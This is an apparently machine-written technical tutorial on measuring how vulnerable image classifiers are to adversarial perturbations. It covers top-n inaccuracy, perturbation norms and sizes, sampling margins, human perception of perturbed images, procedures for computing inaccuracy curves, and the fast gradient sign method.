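# Measuring how vulnerable a classifier is to adversarial attacks: top-1 and top-n inaccuracy at increasing perturbation sizes

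## What is being measured

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a deliberate change to an input, usually a small one, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Most research on these attacks concerns neural networks that name what a photograph shows, where the change can be too slight for a person comparing the two pictures to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs, and reported producing one from every image tried, on every network studied. We therefore learn little from finding that a classifier is vulnerable. Classifiers differ in how often they fail and in how large a change it takes to make them fail, so a measure of vulnerability has to cover both. It gives the share of a set of test images that an attacker can turn into errors without exceeding a stated amount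 of change.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, give three reasons for measuring a classifier's error rate under attack. The most obvious is security, since people have an incentive to slip malware past a scanner or an advertisement past an ad-blocker. (They find the common example of a doctored road sign less convincing, because few attackers would profit from harming a self-driving car.) The second is to stress-test a system even where no attacker exists. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it. The third is scientific. Classifiers that match people on ordinary images can fall to the level of random guessing under changes that would not trouble a person, so the error rate under attack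 is one measure, but only one, of the difference between machine and human vision. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined classifiers trained to withstand attack on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and concluded that resisting attack does not entail categorizing images as people do.

### Scores, ranks and known answers

A classifier takes an input x and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. For an image, x is a row of numbers, one per pixel, or three per pixel in colour. Sorting the labels from highest to lowest score gives a ranking, and the first label is the classifier's answer. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, give an example in which labels 1 to 4 score 0.25, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.45. The ranking is then 4, 1, 3, 2, so the two highest-ranked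 labels are 4 and 1. They break ties arbitrarily.

A ranking can be judged right or wrong only against the input's true label y, so the tester needs a validation set of labelled inputs held back from training. The clean inaccuracy is the share of these inputs that the classifier gets wrong when they are unperturbed, and it is the baseline for every measurement under attack.

### Perturbations and random noise

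A perturbation δ is a list of numbers as long as x, and the attacker submits x + δ in place of x. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Szegedy and colleagues showed how much the intent matters by comparing crafted changes with random noise on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1. One of their networks misread 1.54% of unaltered test digits. Crafted changes with an average size of 0.065 per pixel raised its error on the training digits to 100%. Random noise of size 0.1, about one and a half times as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused 4.3%. In one of their demonstrations, 51% of digits were still classified correctly after noise of size 1 had made them hardly readable.

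*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) explains the gap geometrically. Think of the image as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each number in x. A boundary runs near the point, and beyond it a different label ranks first. The worst-case perturbation points straight at that boundary. A random direction is almost parallel to it, so only about 1/√d of each step moves the image towards the boundary, and random noise must be about √d times as large to change the top label. The result holds exactly in this form for flat boundaries and approximately for slightly curved ones. For an ImageNet photograph, √d is about 400. In the paper's illustration, both kinds of perturbation make a network mistake a cauliflower for an artichoke, but the random noise needed is plainly visible.

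A classifier's robustness to random noise is a poor guide to its robustness to attacks, because even a limited search greatly reduces the size of the perturbation needed. If an attacker can search for the worst perturbation within a randomly selected 1% of the dimensions, it needs to be only about ten times the minimum size.

### The size of a perturbation

"Small" has to become a number, and the usual choice is a norm, a rule for turning the whole row δ into a single size. Four are common. The ℓ0 norm counts how many entries changed (strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the name has stuck). The ℓ1 norm adds up the changes, ignoring their signs. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. Take a greyscale image of just four pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and two ways of altering it:

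| Change to the four pixels | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3, −0.4, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| +0.25, −0.25, +0.25, −0.25 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The two changes are equally large in ℓ2. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 would permit only the second, while a limit of two altered pixels would permit only the first. Real attacks differ in the same way. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan altered on average about 0.5% of the pixels in an ImageNet photograph, a tiny change in ℓ0, whereas most attacks of the time needed to be able to change every pixel.

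The perturbation size ε is the largest value of the norm that the attacker may use, so it must be stated together with the norm. Image researchers often write ε as a fraction of 255, because image files commonly store brightness in steps from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker shift each stored value by at most eight steps. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses that limit for small colour images and relies on limits low enough that the true label should stay the same. This condition is necessary because the classifier would be right to change its answer if the perturbation really turned a cat into a dog.

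### What the attacker wants and knows

A norm and a perturbation size define what the attacker may do, but a complete threat model, as Carlini and colleagues use the term, also states the attacker's goal and knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the particular wrong answer the attacker chose. The goal can also be limited to one kind of mistake. For example, someone defending a malware scanner may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless.

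A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may include every score or just the winning label. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's more careful attack needed the true label's score and the ranking. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not follow.

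### Top-n inaccuracy

The pieces now fit into one definition. Let V be a validation set of N pairs (x, y), and let Tₙ(x) stand for the n highest-ranked labels at x. For a given norm, the top-n inaccuracy at perturbation size ε is

Iₙ(ε) = (1/N) · |{ (x, y) ∈ V : there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and y ∉ Tₙ(x + δ) }|

Top-n inaccuracy is the fraction of validation examples x for which some permitted perturbation δ pushes the true label out of the classifier's top n predictions. For images, x + δ must also be a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white.

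With n = 1, the set Tₙ holds only the classifier's answer, so y falls outside it exactly when that answer is wrong, and top-1 inaccuracy is ordinary misclassification under the worst permitted change. With larger n, the attacker must push y below the n highest-scoring labels. Suppose that label 4 is the true one in the four-label example, and that a perturbation changes the scores to 0.40, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.35. Label 1 is now first and label 4 second, so the example counts as an error for n = 1 but not for n = 2. Scores of 0.35, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.25 would put label 4 third, and the example would count for both. Using n greater than 1 suits products such as search engines and image-recognition services, which often return several labels at once.

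The inaccuracy cannot decrease as ε grows, because every perturbation allowed at a smaller size is also allowed at a larger one. It also cannot increase as n grows, because a label outside the top five, for example, is also outside the top one.

The definition also counts examples that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, because δ = 0 is always allowed. Many papers leave these out and report an attack success rate instead. If a classifier gets 10 of 100 clean images wrong and an attack causes errors on 45 of the other 90, the success rate is 50% and the inaccuracy is 55%. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) gives a formula for the same idea, but it tracks the label that the network ranked first before the attack, which is the true label only where the network was originally correct.

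The inaccuracy takes the worst-case perturbation for each image and averages the results over all images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that if a classifier stays correct on 90% of images at ε = 4/255, that figure gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack, which may be the ones an auditor cares about most.

### Why the exact value is usually out of reach

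The words "there is a δ" make this property hard to measure. To settle a single image, the tester must either find a harmful perturbation or rule out every perturbation of the permitted size. For a typical ImageNet input, these perturbations fill a region with about 150,000 dimensions. A tester can estimate average behaviour under noise from the mean of a few hundred samples, but cannot estimate the worst case this way. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means no known method stays fast on every case as the problem grows. Some programs can in principle decide every image, but *E-Globe* (2026) reports that they still scale poorly to large networks.

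Testers run attacks, which are algorithms that search for harmful perturbations. When an attack finds a perturbation δ for an input x, anyone can verify it by feeding x + δ to the classifier. A failed search does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, because the algorithm may have missed one, perhaps by taking steps of the wrong length or stopping too early.

A mathematical proof can show that an image has no harmful perturbation within the limit. Such proofs also exist for top-n inaccuracy. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019) derives a radius within which a label is sure to stay among the k highest-ranked. Attacks find harmful perturbations for some images, proofs show that others are safe, and the rest are undecided. The share of images with a known harmful perturbation is a lower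 bound on the inaccuracy, and adding the undecided images gives an upper bound. Some papers instead report robust accuracy, which is one minus the inaccuracy, so attacks give its upper bound and proofs give its lower bound.

The gap between the bounds can be large even for a small network. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) studied an MNIST classifier with a clean inaccuracy of 26.13%. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.4, a standard gradient-based attack, strong for its time, found errors on 39.22% of the digits, and the best earlier proof showed only that the inaccuracy could not exceed 62.49%. The paper's own program determined whether each digit could be misclassified, and the true inaccuracy was 48.98%, so the attack had missed almost one digit in ten.

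Testers can rarely determine the exact inaccuracy of a larger network, so they are left with an interval. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a network that sorts small colour images into ten classes. At an ℓ2 perturbation size of 32/255, an attack showed that the network's inaccuracy was at least 36.5%, and the paper's proof method showed that it was at most 51%. An older proof method could guarantee only that it was at most 99.5%. A high upper bound may therefore result from a weak proof, and a low lower bound from a weak attack. For one of the paper's MNIST networks, trained in a way that makes proofs easier, the two bounds met at 15.5%.

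## Choosing the images, the norm and the range of perturbation sizes

Attacks and proofs bound a classifier's inaccuracy only for the images and perturbation limit the tester chooses. The tester makes both choices before running any attack, and either can change the result by more than the difference between two competing models.

### How many images

The ImageNet validation set holds 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, and attacking all of them thoroughly at several perturbation sizes takes a lot of computing. Many testers therefore use a subset. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, used five validation images per class, 5,000 in all, citing the computation required. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports robust accuracies on 1,000 randomly drawn validation images. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks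 Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, used one ImageNet photograph per class but all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

Inaccuracy measured on a subset of images is only an estimate. If a tester draws N images at random and a share p of them count as errors, the 95% margin is about ±1.96·√(p(1 − p)/N). The margin is widest at an inaccuracy of 50%, where 1,000 images give about ±3.1 points, 5,000 give ±1.4, 10,000 give ±1.0 and 50,000 give ±0.4. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The ±0.4 for the full validation set is the margin for estimating inaccuracy on new photographs from the same source; inaccuracy on the validation set itself has no sampling error when every image is tested. Drawing the same number of images from every class narrows the margin slightly, because the sample can no longer contain too many images from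 a difficult class by chance.

This formula accounts only for the error from sampling images at random. An attack that misses harmful perturbations makes the measured inaccuracy too low, no matter how many images are tested. Once the margin of error is about one percentage point, using extra computing for a stronger attack may help more than testing more images.

Comparing two models calls for the same images in both tests. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives results for two large networks, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, on the same 1,000 photographs at an ℓ∞ size of 4/255. Their inaccuracies were 39.9% and 37.7%, a difference of 22 images. Had each network faced its own random sample, the margin on that difference would be about ±4.3 points, and the comparison would settle nothing. With shared images, those that defeat both networks or neither drop out, and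 only the disagreements matter. If b images defeat only one network and c defeat only the other, the difference is (b − c)/N and its margin is about

±1.96·√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

Suppose the two networks disagreed on 60 images, split 41 to 19. The 2.2-point lead would then exceed the margin of ±1.5 points. If they disagreed on 200, split 111 to 89, the margin would be ±2.8 points and the lead could be chance. Readers can't tell from the published percentages which case applies, so a tester should keep the result for every image. Per-image results are also needed to judge small improvements to one model. Wang's modified classifiers gained between 1.5 and 2.7 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet, while two independent samples of 5,000 images would leave a margin of about ±2.0 points on the difference between accuracies near 50%.

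The images should also stay the same at every perturbation size. With a new sample at each size, the inaccuracy curve could dip by chance, although the true inaccuracy never falls as ε grows.

### Images the model already gets wrong

Images that the model already misclassifies count as errors without an attack, so many testers attack only the images it classifies correctly. This saves computation and doesn't distort the results if the tester adds the original errors back afterwards. If the tester leaves them out, each model is tested on its own set of images, a problem that Shirian and colleagues point out in their own comparisons.

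The distortion can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose we test two models on 1,000 images. Model A gets 100 wrong when they are clean and 500 wrong under attack, so the attack succeeds on 400 of 900, or 44%. Model B gets 300 wrong when they are clean and 550 under attack, so the attack succeeds on 250 of 700, or 36%. Model B looks more robust, yet it makes more errors than A both with and without an attack. Its 300 clean errors probably include many of the difficult images that would have been easiest to attack.

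Some testers restore a common set by keeping only the images that every model classifies correctly. This makes the comparison fair, but it changes what they are measuring. The four networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* classified between 71.0% and 79.7% of the clean photographs correctly, so a common set could hold at most 710 of the 1,000 and would discard at least 87 that the best network got right. The discarded images are likely to lie near a boundary between labels, where a small perturbation is enough to change the label, so the inaccuracy on the remaining images will tend to be too low, especially at small ε. A model's measured inaccuracy also depends on which other models are tested, because adding one weak classifier shrinks the set for all of them.

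It is safer to count all the images and record separately which ones each model got wrong at ε = 0. Readers can then compute the result for a common subset from the same records, but they could not compute the result for all the images from a table of success rates on filtered images.

### Units, normalisation and resolution

Papers write the same ℓ∞ limit as 8 if brightness runs from 0 to 255, or as 8/255 (about 0.031) if it runs from 0 to 1. Rounding the limit matters little. For example, *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used 0.03 for CIFAR-10, which is 7.65 brightness steps instead of 8.

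A much larger error can come from normalisation. Before passing an image to the network, most software subtracts each colour channel's average brightness and divides by its standard deviation. For ImageNet the standard deviations are about 0.225 on the 0–1 scale, so a raw change of 4/255 becomes a change of about 0.07 after normalisation. A tester who mistakenly applies the 4/255 limit to the normalised numbers allows a raw change of only about 0.9/255, less than one brightness step, and the model will look far more robust than it is. Shirian and colleagues avoid this by defining every limit and measurement on the raw 0–1 image and treating normalisation as the first layer of the model.

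Resolution matters most for norms that add up changes across the image. If an attacker changes each of d numbers by exactly ε, the squares sum to dε² and the ℓ2 norm is ε√d. An input of 224×224 pixels in three colours has d = 150,528, and √d is about 388. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 thus permits an ℓ2 norm of up to 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1. An ℓ2 limit of 6.1 is still much looser than this ℓ∞ limit. It allows every perturbation that the ℓ∞ limit allows, so the inaccuracy under it must be at least as high. It also allows the attacker to change 37 of the numbers from 0 to 1, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

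For a 32×32 colour image, the same calculation at 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of only 1.7. On a 448×448 input, an ℓ2 norm of 6.1 spread evenly changes each number by 2/255 instead of 4/255. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 size therefore means little without the resolution of the image the attacker perturbed. Attackers usually perturb the resized and cropped image that goes into the model, since the original photographs differ in size.

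The tester must also measure the perturbation from the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack that ran for up to 20 rounds. The code limited each round's change to 8/255 but measured that change from the previous round's output. The total perturbation was therefore about 15.8/255 after two rounds and about 30.5/255 after four, and could reach 160/255 after 20. The attackers had reported almost no robust accuracy for a defence that combines several resolutions of the image, and they acknowledged the mistake. With the limit properly enforced, Fort, who co-designed the defence, found robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. That figure was preliminary and came from a stronger version of the model than the one originally attacked, so the bug does not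 explain the whole difference. Subtracting the original image from the final one for each successful attack and recomputing the norm would have caught the bug.

### Which norm

ℓ∞ is the most studied choice, and RobustBench keeps rankings only for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, so these two allow the most comparisons with published results. They do not cover every weakness. Liang and colleagues attacked two networks trained to resist other kinds of perturbation, one of them ℓ2, on a 100-class portion of ImageNet. Under an ℓ1 limit of 1,200, both had a robust accuracy of 0%. A low inaccuracy under one norm is weak evidence about another, and a tester with no particular attacker in mind has good reason to report at least two.

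There is almost no standard limit for ℓ1 perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues used a limit of 12 and Shirian and colleagues used 4. On ImageNet, they used 1,200 and 20, respectively.

The norm also leaves open how the attacker spreads the change. With an ℓ1 limit of 20, an attacker can change 20 numbers from black to white, or thousands by an amount nobody would see. Shirian and colleagues added a second limit on the change to any single number. Across 18 combinations of attack, data set and ordinarily trained model, caps of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success while cutting the median largest change by 80%. Attacks on those models mostly didn't need the conspicuous speckles that ℓ1 attacks tend to produce, although the caps that worked varied widely and models trained to resist attack behaved less uniformly. A tester can impose both limits if visibility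 matters to the threat model.

### Which sizes

The usual ℓ∞ sizes are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and Wang's 2026 experiments still use them. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert objected in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) that papers adopt such sizes without giving reasons. Of 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, twelve reported results at a single size. Three years later, Liang and colleagues looked for a rigorous justification of the usual sizes, found none, and suspected that researchers had chosen them purely from experience. They also observed that other sizes would meet RobustBench's condition that a perturbation should not change the true label.

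Risse and colleagues propose judging ε against the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. This distance is a rough guide to how much an image must change before its true class changes. The table gives the smallest such distance in each of four data sets, and half that distance, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Half | Smallest ℓ2 distance | Half |
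|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.88 | 0.44 | 3.03 | 1.52 |
| Fashion-MNIST (greyscale clothing) | 0.36 | 0.18 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 3.61 | 1.81 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Half the distance matters because two images with different labels can then both be perturbed to the midpoint between them. The classifier gives the midpoint one label, so at least one of the two images must count as an error. At the full distance, each image is a permitted perturbation of the other, so a classifier that withstands every attack on one must misclassify the other even when it is clean. An ℓ∞ size of 0.3 is therefore reasonable for MNIST but impossible to withstand for traffic signs. The ℓ2 columns show a similar problem. A limit of 0.5 is common for CIFAR-10 and well inside the safe range, but for traffic signs of the same 32×32 resolution it exceeds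 half the smallest distance.

By this standard, the customary sizes are conservative. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that, except for a handful of noisy examples, differently labelled images in standard data sets are at least three to seven times the usual ε apart. However, a single mislabelled or near-duplicate pair can set this minimum distance, and adding examples can lower it but never raise it. Risse and colleagues computed most of their minimum distances from 10,000 examples. The distance between classes also doesn't determine the best perturbation size. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) derived a reference size from that distance and compared it with the size that worked best in training. The best size was about twice the reference on two-dimensional data and less than a fifth of it on CIFAR-10.

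Since there is no strong reason to prefer any single perturbation size, it is more practical to use a grid of sizes, which also guards against relying on a ranking that changes with ε. The grid should include zero and the customary value, with most of its points where the curve is rising. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, Risse and colleagues measured an inaccuracy of 60% at 1/255, 99% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255, so nearly all of the rise occurs below the sizes most papers report. The inaccuracy of a network trained for provable robustness rose from 43% to 73% over the same range, so that network needs larger sizes as well. Doubling the size at each step from 0.25/255 to 16/255 or beyond covers both cases and requires about seven attacks per image.

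A short trial can find the range of perturbation sizes over which inaccuracy rises. Liang and colleagues attacked 88 CIFAR-10 images, searching for the smallest harmful perturbation to each. For a network trained to resist attack, the median ℓ∞ size was about 0.025, or 6/255. The attack had succeeded on half the images by that size, so a useful grid for that network would include several sizes on either side of it. With 88 images, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, which is too wide for a final result but narrow enough to place the grid.

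### When the picture no longer shows its class

Results are meaningful only up to some perturbation size, because larger perturbations change what the picture actually shows. People notice perturbations well below that size, so testing whether they can see a perturbation is different from testing whether they can still recognise what is in the picture.

How visible a perturbation is depends heavily on how the test is run. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw face photographs beside their perturbed versions and had to say which was altered, or that the two were the same. They were wrong 65% of the time at 4/255 (close to chance with three possible answers), 39% at 8/255 and 12% at 16/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that observers detected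 most perturbations from 4/255 upwards and over 80% at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people judged a mix of clean and perturbed images without seeing the matching originals, and identified 27.4% of the perturbed ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. Visibility also depends on the attack. When participants in the same study chose the 20 most altered of 40 images, all perturbed at 16/255, they chose 84% of those from one attack and about 30% of those from another.

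Computed measures of image difference have the same limitation. *RAID* (2025) presents a set of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. It reports that a standard similarity score, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.85 at a perturbation size of 8/255 to 0.47 at 32/255. Its creators decline to call even the smaller perturbations imperceptible on that basis.

A perturbed image's label still holds if its class can be recognized, and the best evidence on this is for the customary perturbation size, 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network with an inaccuracy of 26.29% at that size, a record low at the time. They then showed the 2,629 images it had misclassified to three people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. They counted a label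 as valid if at least two of the four raters named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the images, more than a quarter, no longer showed their class. For 39% of the 727, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

The study estimated average human accuracy on the full attacked set at 90.46%, assuming that people would classify all the remaining images correctly. Removing the 727 images lowers the network's inaccuracy from 26.29% to 20.51%. The raters were members of the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that they are hard to recognize even when clean. But the same people were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked versions than on the originals, so low resolution alone does not explain the drop.

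How much a perturbation changes what people see also depends on the network it was designed against. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that perturbations designed against ordinary networks barely changed people's answers, while those designed against networks trained to resist attack disrupted them severely, at ℓ2 sizes well below the typical distance between two natural images. This weakens the case for treating the distance between classes as a safe range, because an attacker can produce a convincing picture of another class with a perturbation much smaller than the distance to a real example of it. It also makes the most robust models' errors at a given ε more open to dispute, so a benchmark may understate their lead. Fort reports a small example at 8/255, in which a lecture audience saw two images, chose from a short list of answers, and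 agreed with the attacked model that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain.

At much larger sizes, keeping the original label is no longer a sign of good vision. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) searched for big perturbations that leave the model's correct answer unchanged. At an ℓ2 size of 16 on CIFAR-10, the attacked model still gave the original label every time, with almost complete confidence, although the pictures looked like coloured noise. A second network, standing in for a human viewer, recognised 48.5% of them, compared with about 15% of pictures altered by random noise of the same size. A trial with five people supported the gap between model and viewer but was too small to confirm the comparison with random noise.

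Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, offer a way to raise ε without letting one data point turn into another. Around each point x lies its Voronoi cell, the region closer to x than to any other point in the data set. Their attacker must stay inside that cell as well as within ε:

R(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and ‖x′ − x‖ < ‖x′ − z‖ for every other data point z }

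The cells never overlap, so no clean example can serve as an attack on another, and a classifier can in principle be perfect at any ε. When ε is below half the smallest distance between any two data points, the extra condition excludes no perturbations and the result equals ordinary robust accuracy.

The proposal has a serious drawback. Kim and colleagues prove that, as ε grows without limit, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest stored example, gets the best possible score on the training data, and that any classifier with the same score can differ from it only on the borders between cells. The measure therefore rewards agreement with a method that handles new photographs poorly when it compares them pixel by pixel. It applies only to a fixed set of points, and adding images changes the cells. It also has the weakness of any pixel distance, since a perturbed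 image of a cat may look like a dog to everyone but still be closest to the original cat image.

No formula can yet replace having people look at the perturbed images. For each model, a tester can show people a sample of the successful attacks at each perturbation size, without the originals, and mark on the inaccuracy curve the size at which people stop agreeing with the original label. Results for larger sizes can stay on the graph as a check on the attack, but they no longer measure the classifier's mistakes.

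## Computing top-1 inaccuracy at each perturbation size

After choosing the images, the norm and the range of perturbation sizes, the tester has to find out which images an attacker can turn into errors at each size. One way is to attack every image at each size in turn and count the errors. The other is to search once for the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each image, then compute the whole inaccuracy curve from the sizes of those perturbations. The two methods would give identical curves if attacks always found the perturbation they were searching for whenever one existed.

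Suppose that ten images have these minimum distances, in units of 1/255: 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. The first is 0 because the classifier gets that image wrong without any perturbation. An image counts as an error at every ε that is at least as large as its minimum distance, which gives this curve:

| ε (in units of 1/255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among ten images | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
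| Top-1 inaccuracy | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

### The fixed-budget procedure

A fixed-budget attack searches for an error within a given ε. To build a curve from such attacks:

1. Classify the clean images, and count each one whose true label does not come first as an error at every size.
2. Take the smallest non-zero ε on the grid and run every attack on each remaining image within that limit.
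3. Check each success by feeding x + δ back to the classifier, recomputing the norm of δ from the original image and confirming that every pixel is valid.
4. Mark the image as an error at this ε if at least one attack passed the check.
5. Divide the number of errors, including those from step 1, by the number of images.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the next ε.

Step 4 keeps the worst result for each image because an attacker needs only one attack to work. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used this procedure with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks described below, at several ℓ∞ perturbation sizes on 1,024 validation images per model.

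### The minimum-norm procedure

A minimum-norm attack has no preset limit and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The steps are:

1. Give distance 0 to every image that the classifier gets wrong when clean.
2. Run every attack on each remaining image, check the successes as before, and compute the norm of each successful perturbation.
3. Record the smallest of these norms as the image's distance d, or infinity if every attack failed.
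4. Sort the distances.
5. For any ε, count the distances that do not exceed it and divide by the number of images N:

I₁(ε) = (1/N) · |{ i : dᵢ ≤ ε }|

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, rearrange the same formula to give robust accuracy. An attack can overestimate an image's minimum distance but never underestimate it, so the measured inaccuracy is a lower bound at every ε. The main advantage of minimum-norm attacks is that the tester can choose the perturbation sizes afterwards without running a new attack for each ε. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, recommend them for this reason.

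### Binary search for each image

A fixed-budget attack can also be used to estimate an image's minimum distance. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran a binary search on ε for each image. Take the image above whose minimum distance is 6/255, and suppose the attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists within the budget. It succeeds at 16/255 and 8/255 but fails at 4/255, so the distance lies between 4/255 and 8/255. It then succeeds at 6/255 and fails at 5/255, 5.5/255 and 5.75/255, which narrows the range to between 5.75/255 and 6/255. The search takes seven attacks. A grid of seven sizes, doubling from 0.25/255 to 16/255, takes the same number but only places the distance between 4/255 and 8/255.

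The binary search is reliable only if an attack that succeeds at one size also succeeds at every larger size, and real attacks sometimes don't. For one-step attacks, Dong and colleagues describe in their appendix a line search that runs before the binary search. A line search tries sizes in turn until one works, so it is less likely to return a size far above the smallest that works.

### Carrying errors forward

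If any attack makes the classifier mislabel an image at one perturbation size, that image also counts as an error at every larger size, because a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. This holds even if the attacks run at the larger sizes fail.

Suppose an attack finds all seven errors at 4/255 in the ten-image example. At 8/255 it finds the two new errors but misses three of the earlier ones. The raw count is then six, or 60%, while carrying the earlier errors forward gives the correct count of nine, or 90%.

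The corrected curve is the better estimate, but the tester should keep the raw curve too. The corrected curve can never fall, so it doesn't show the drop from 70% to 60%. That drop shows that the attack is missing errors at 8/255. The attack may also be missing other errors at 8/255 that it didn't find at any smaller size.

A tester could save computation by skipping images that an attack has already broken at a smaller size. The corrected curve would be the same, but there would be no raw curve to inspect. A reasonable compromise is to skip broken images in general, but attack a random hundred or so images at every size, whether or not they have already been broken.

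### Converting success rates

An attack success rate that leaves out the clean errors can be converted into an inaccuracy. Let c be the clean inaccuracy and s the success rate among the initially correct images at some ε. Of N images, cN are wrong from the start, and the attack turns s(1 − c)N of the others into errors. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

I₁(ε) = c + (1 − c) · s

In the ten-image example at 4/255, c is 0.1 and the attack succeeds on six of the nine images that the classifier initially labeled correctly. The inaccuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 6/9 = 0.7, as in the table.

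The formula works only if c and s are measured on the same images and s is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. Pan, Wu and colleagues, in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), define the success rate as the share of all test images that the classifier gets wrong under attack, which is already the inaccuracy. The rate in the example would be 70% by their definition and 67% by Dong and colleagues' definition for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by all the images but count only those given the wrong label that the attacker chose. This omits images given other wrong labels, so a targeted rate is a lower bound on the inaccuracy and can't be converted to it.

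### One gradient step: the fast gradient sign method

Most white-box attacks use a loss, a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to an error, and its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Computing the classifier's scores takes one forward pass through the network, and computing the gradient also takes one backward pass. Researchers therefore measure how much computation an attack uses by counting passes.

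The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The formula follows from treating the loss as a linear function of the image. If g is the gradient, a perturbation δ raises the loss by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d. An ℓ∞ limit lets each δᵢ range from −ε to ε, so the loss rises most, by ε‖g‖₁, when every number in the image moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best step is εg/‖g‖₂. Either version takes one forward and one backward pass, plus a forward pass to check the result.

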